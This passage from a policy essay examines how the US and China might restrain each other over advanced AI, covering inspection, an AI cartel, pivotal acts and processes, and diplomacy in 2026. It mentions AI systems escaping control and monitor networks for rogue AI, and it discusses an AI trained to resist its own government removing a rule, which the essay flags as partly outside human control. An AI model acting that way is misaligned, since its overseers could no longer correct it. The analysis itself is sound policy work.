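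Mazarr's plan depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields years ahead of others and discoveries taking time to become products or weapons. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. The main dangers would be terrorists and AI systems that escape control, which threaten both countries and give them something to cooperate on. He expected the first serious incidents within months, and the swarm of agents that Amodei described in September fits that prediction.

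The pace of AI research in 2026 fits Mazarr's argument less well. Models have improved faster than the usual trends, although it may still take years to turn that improvement into military power. Mazarr concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change how both governments behave. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep when each side most needed the other to keep it.

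A state could also try to make its promises believable by building them into its AI. One example is Delaney's rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. An operator can delete a written instruction in seconds, but removing a rule the model learned in training requires retraining, which might take days. Foreign inspectors could test a model, record a digital fingerprint of its weights, and check later that the same model was still running, but only on computers they knew about.

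A rule that the American president can cancel won't reassure Beijing. Delaney's other suggestion, a duty to block any successor that lacks the rule, would help here, because the AI itself would resist attempts to remove the rule. But an AI that refuses to let its own government change it is partly outside human control. That ought to worry everybody, and both governments say that losing control of AI is one of the dangers they want to avoid.

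### Making progress visible

Arms control usually depends on inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" where inspection works badly. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who looked that closely would learn too much about the country being inspected.

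Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it is isolated from most other industries and weapons, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or its car industry. To check a leading AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses the model, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an AI version of the IAEA fundamentally flawed.

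Governments may be able to reduce the pressure to attack by making different kinds of AI projects easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched satellites from pads above ground, so anyone could tell which was which. The two governments made those choices for other reasons, but governments could deliberately make similar ones for AI.

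Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put verifiable digital marks on military AI, run it on separate hardware and networks, and require it to show how it reaches decisions. Members would audit each other, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow the rules to buy the best military systems. They model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members barred India from sensitive nuclear technology until 2008. Companies might join to keep their customers. American chemical manufacturers accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

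The plan would not cover every route to a pivotal act. A cartel that labels military AI would show how many AI-guided missiles China has, but an intelligence recursion could take place entirely inside a civilian company. A state could also cheat by using an unlabeled civilian model for military work, and the US military already runs Claude on Amazon's commercial cloud. Vaynman and Volpe say in a note that the cartel is possible only if secret cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to build AGI can't use it to eliminate its adversaries. Many people who want or fear a pivotal act assume the opposite.

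Counting chips and measuring electricity use would expose fewer secrets than reading code, but would also reveal less about progress. Inspectors would still need time to catch a cheat. If they had a 20% chance each month of finding a hidden project, they would have a 93% chance of finding it within a year, but only a 36% chance within two months. The faster a hidden project could finish, the higher that monthly chance would need to be.

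### Replacing the single act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) accepts that humanity may need to change course sharply, but objects to having one laboratory, government or AI do it alone. In a pivotal process, many institutions each carry out part of the change, which lets it happen piece by piece and gives rivals less reason to panic.

His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution forced it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it on their own territory.

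Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia if a rogue AI seemed to be running there.

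Critch could answer the last question by letting each country control the devices on its own soil. But the devices would be tempting targets, since anyone who hacked them could shut down a country's computers without firing a missile. Another commenter argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough to be hackable. It would also make mistakes. If it checked 1,000 data centres every day and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, the chance of at least one false alarm each year would be about 31%.

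Others would rather improve the single act than replace it. In a post listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, Otto Barten urges readers to reconsider the pivotal act and offers "a better version of it". An act by an elected government or a broad alliance would be easier to justify than one by a private laboratory. But a nuclear-armed country that had not agreed to the act would still see foreigners disabling its computers.

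Members of a shared project avoid this problem by building advanced AI together. In the first RAND example, a country gained 24 and lost 15 by accelerating. If sharing raised the loser's payoff from 20 to 80, a country would gain only 6 by accelerating. Each country would then do best to hold back unless it thought the other was more than 60% likely to be cheating.

Countries that share an AI project have to make the sharing hard to cancel. They could encrypt the model's weights so that running it required a key from each country, though engineers who had worked on it could still go home and help build another. Each partner would also suspect the other of keeping a better project secret, and would have to decide how much of its own work to hand over first, a problem that contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan. A smaller project that included American allies but excluded China would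 be easier to set up. Mueller thinks it might reassure Beijing slightly if the allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. But Beijing might equally see it as a larger effort to build advanced AI before China does.

### Diplomacy by December 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks about AI. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they told their officials to set up a channel for discussing it, according to CNAS. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations.

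During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

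The incident channel could help in a situation like the earlier case of malware in a Chinese missile-warning network. If Washington were willing to admit what it had done, it could use the channel to explain within minutes. In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

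Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It might prevent an automated system from starting a war by mistake, but it would not stop a president from ordering a pivotal act, since a human would have made that decision.

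The cooperation is limited. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

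Wider efforts have produced less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Security Council could not impose such a framework on the United States or China, since both have a veto.

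Amodei's November plan for American legislation is more specific. It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would also give other countries more warning. In the earlier example, a project took two months while a foreign agency needed four months to notice it. One 90-day wait would stretch the project to five months and leave the foreign government one month to respond. But two waits would take six months, which could use up most or all of the American lead if China didn't wait too.

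### What would bind a state with everything at stake

A government that thinks it is about to win or lose everything will break a promise if it can do so safely. A limit on the government likely to win therefore holds only if escaping the limit takes longer than rivals need to notice and respond. The times below are rough estimates.

| Limit | How a government could escape it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
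| Promise not to attack | Order the attack | Hours |
| Waiting period between models | Suspend the rule | Days |
| Rule trained into an AI | Retrain the AI | Days or weeks |
| Jointly controlled model | Train another one alone | Months |
| Cap on large data centres | Build more of them | Four months or longer |
| Cap on making advanced chips | Build new factories | Years |

If rivals need four months to notice and another two to respond, only the cap on chips would clearly work. But the cap would have to cover chips that companies already own, most of which are in the United States, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less computing power. No government has proposed such a cap in the talks between the United States and China.

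The likely loser is harder to restrain, since the threat of retaliation does little to deter a government that expects to be destroyed anyway. To hold back, it has to believe that it can survive losing. A share in a joint project might persuade it, if it trusted its partners. Nuclear forces that the winner cannot disarm would be more convincing, and it can build those without anyone's agreement. China's growing nuclear arsenal alarms Washington, but it may also make Beijing less likely to bomb an American data centre out of fear.
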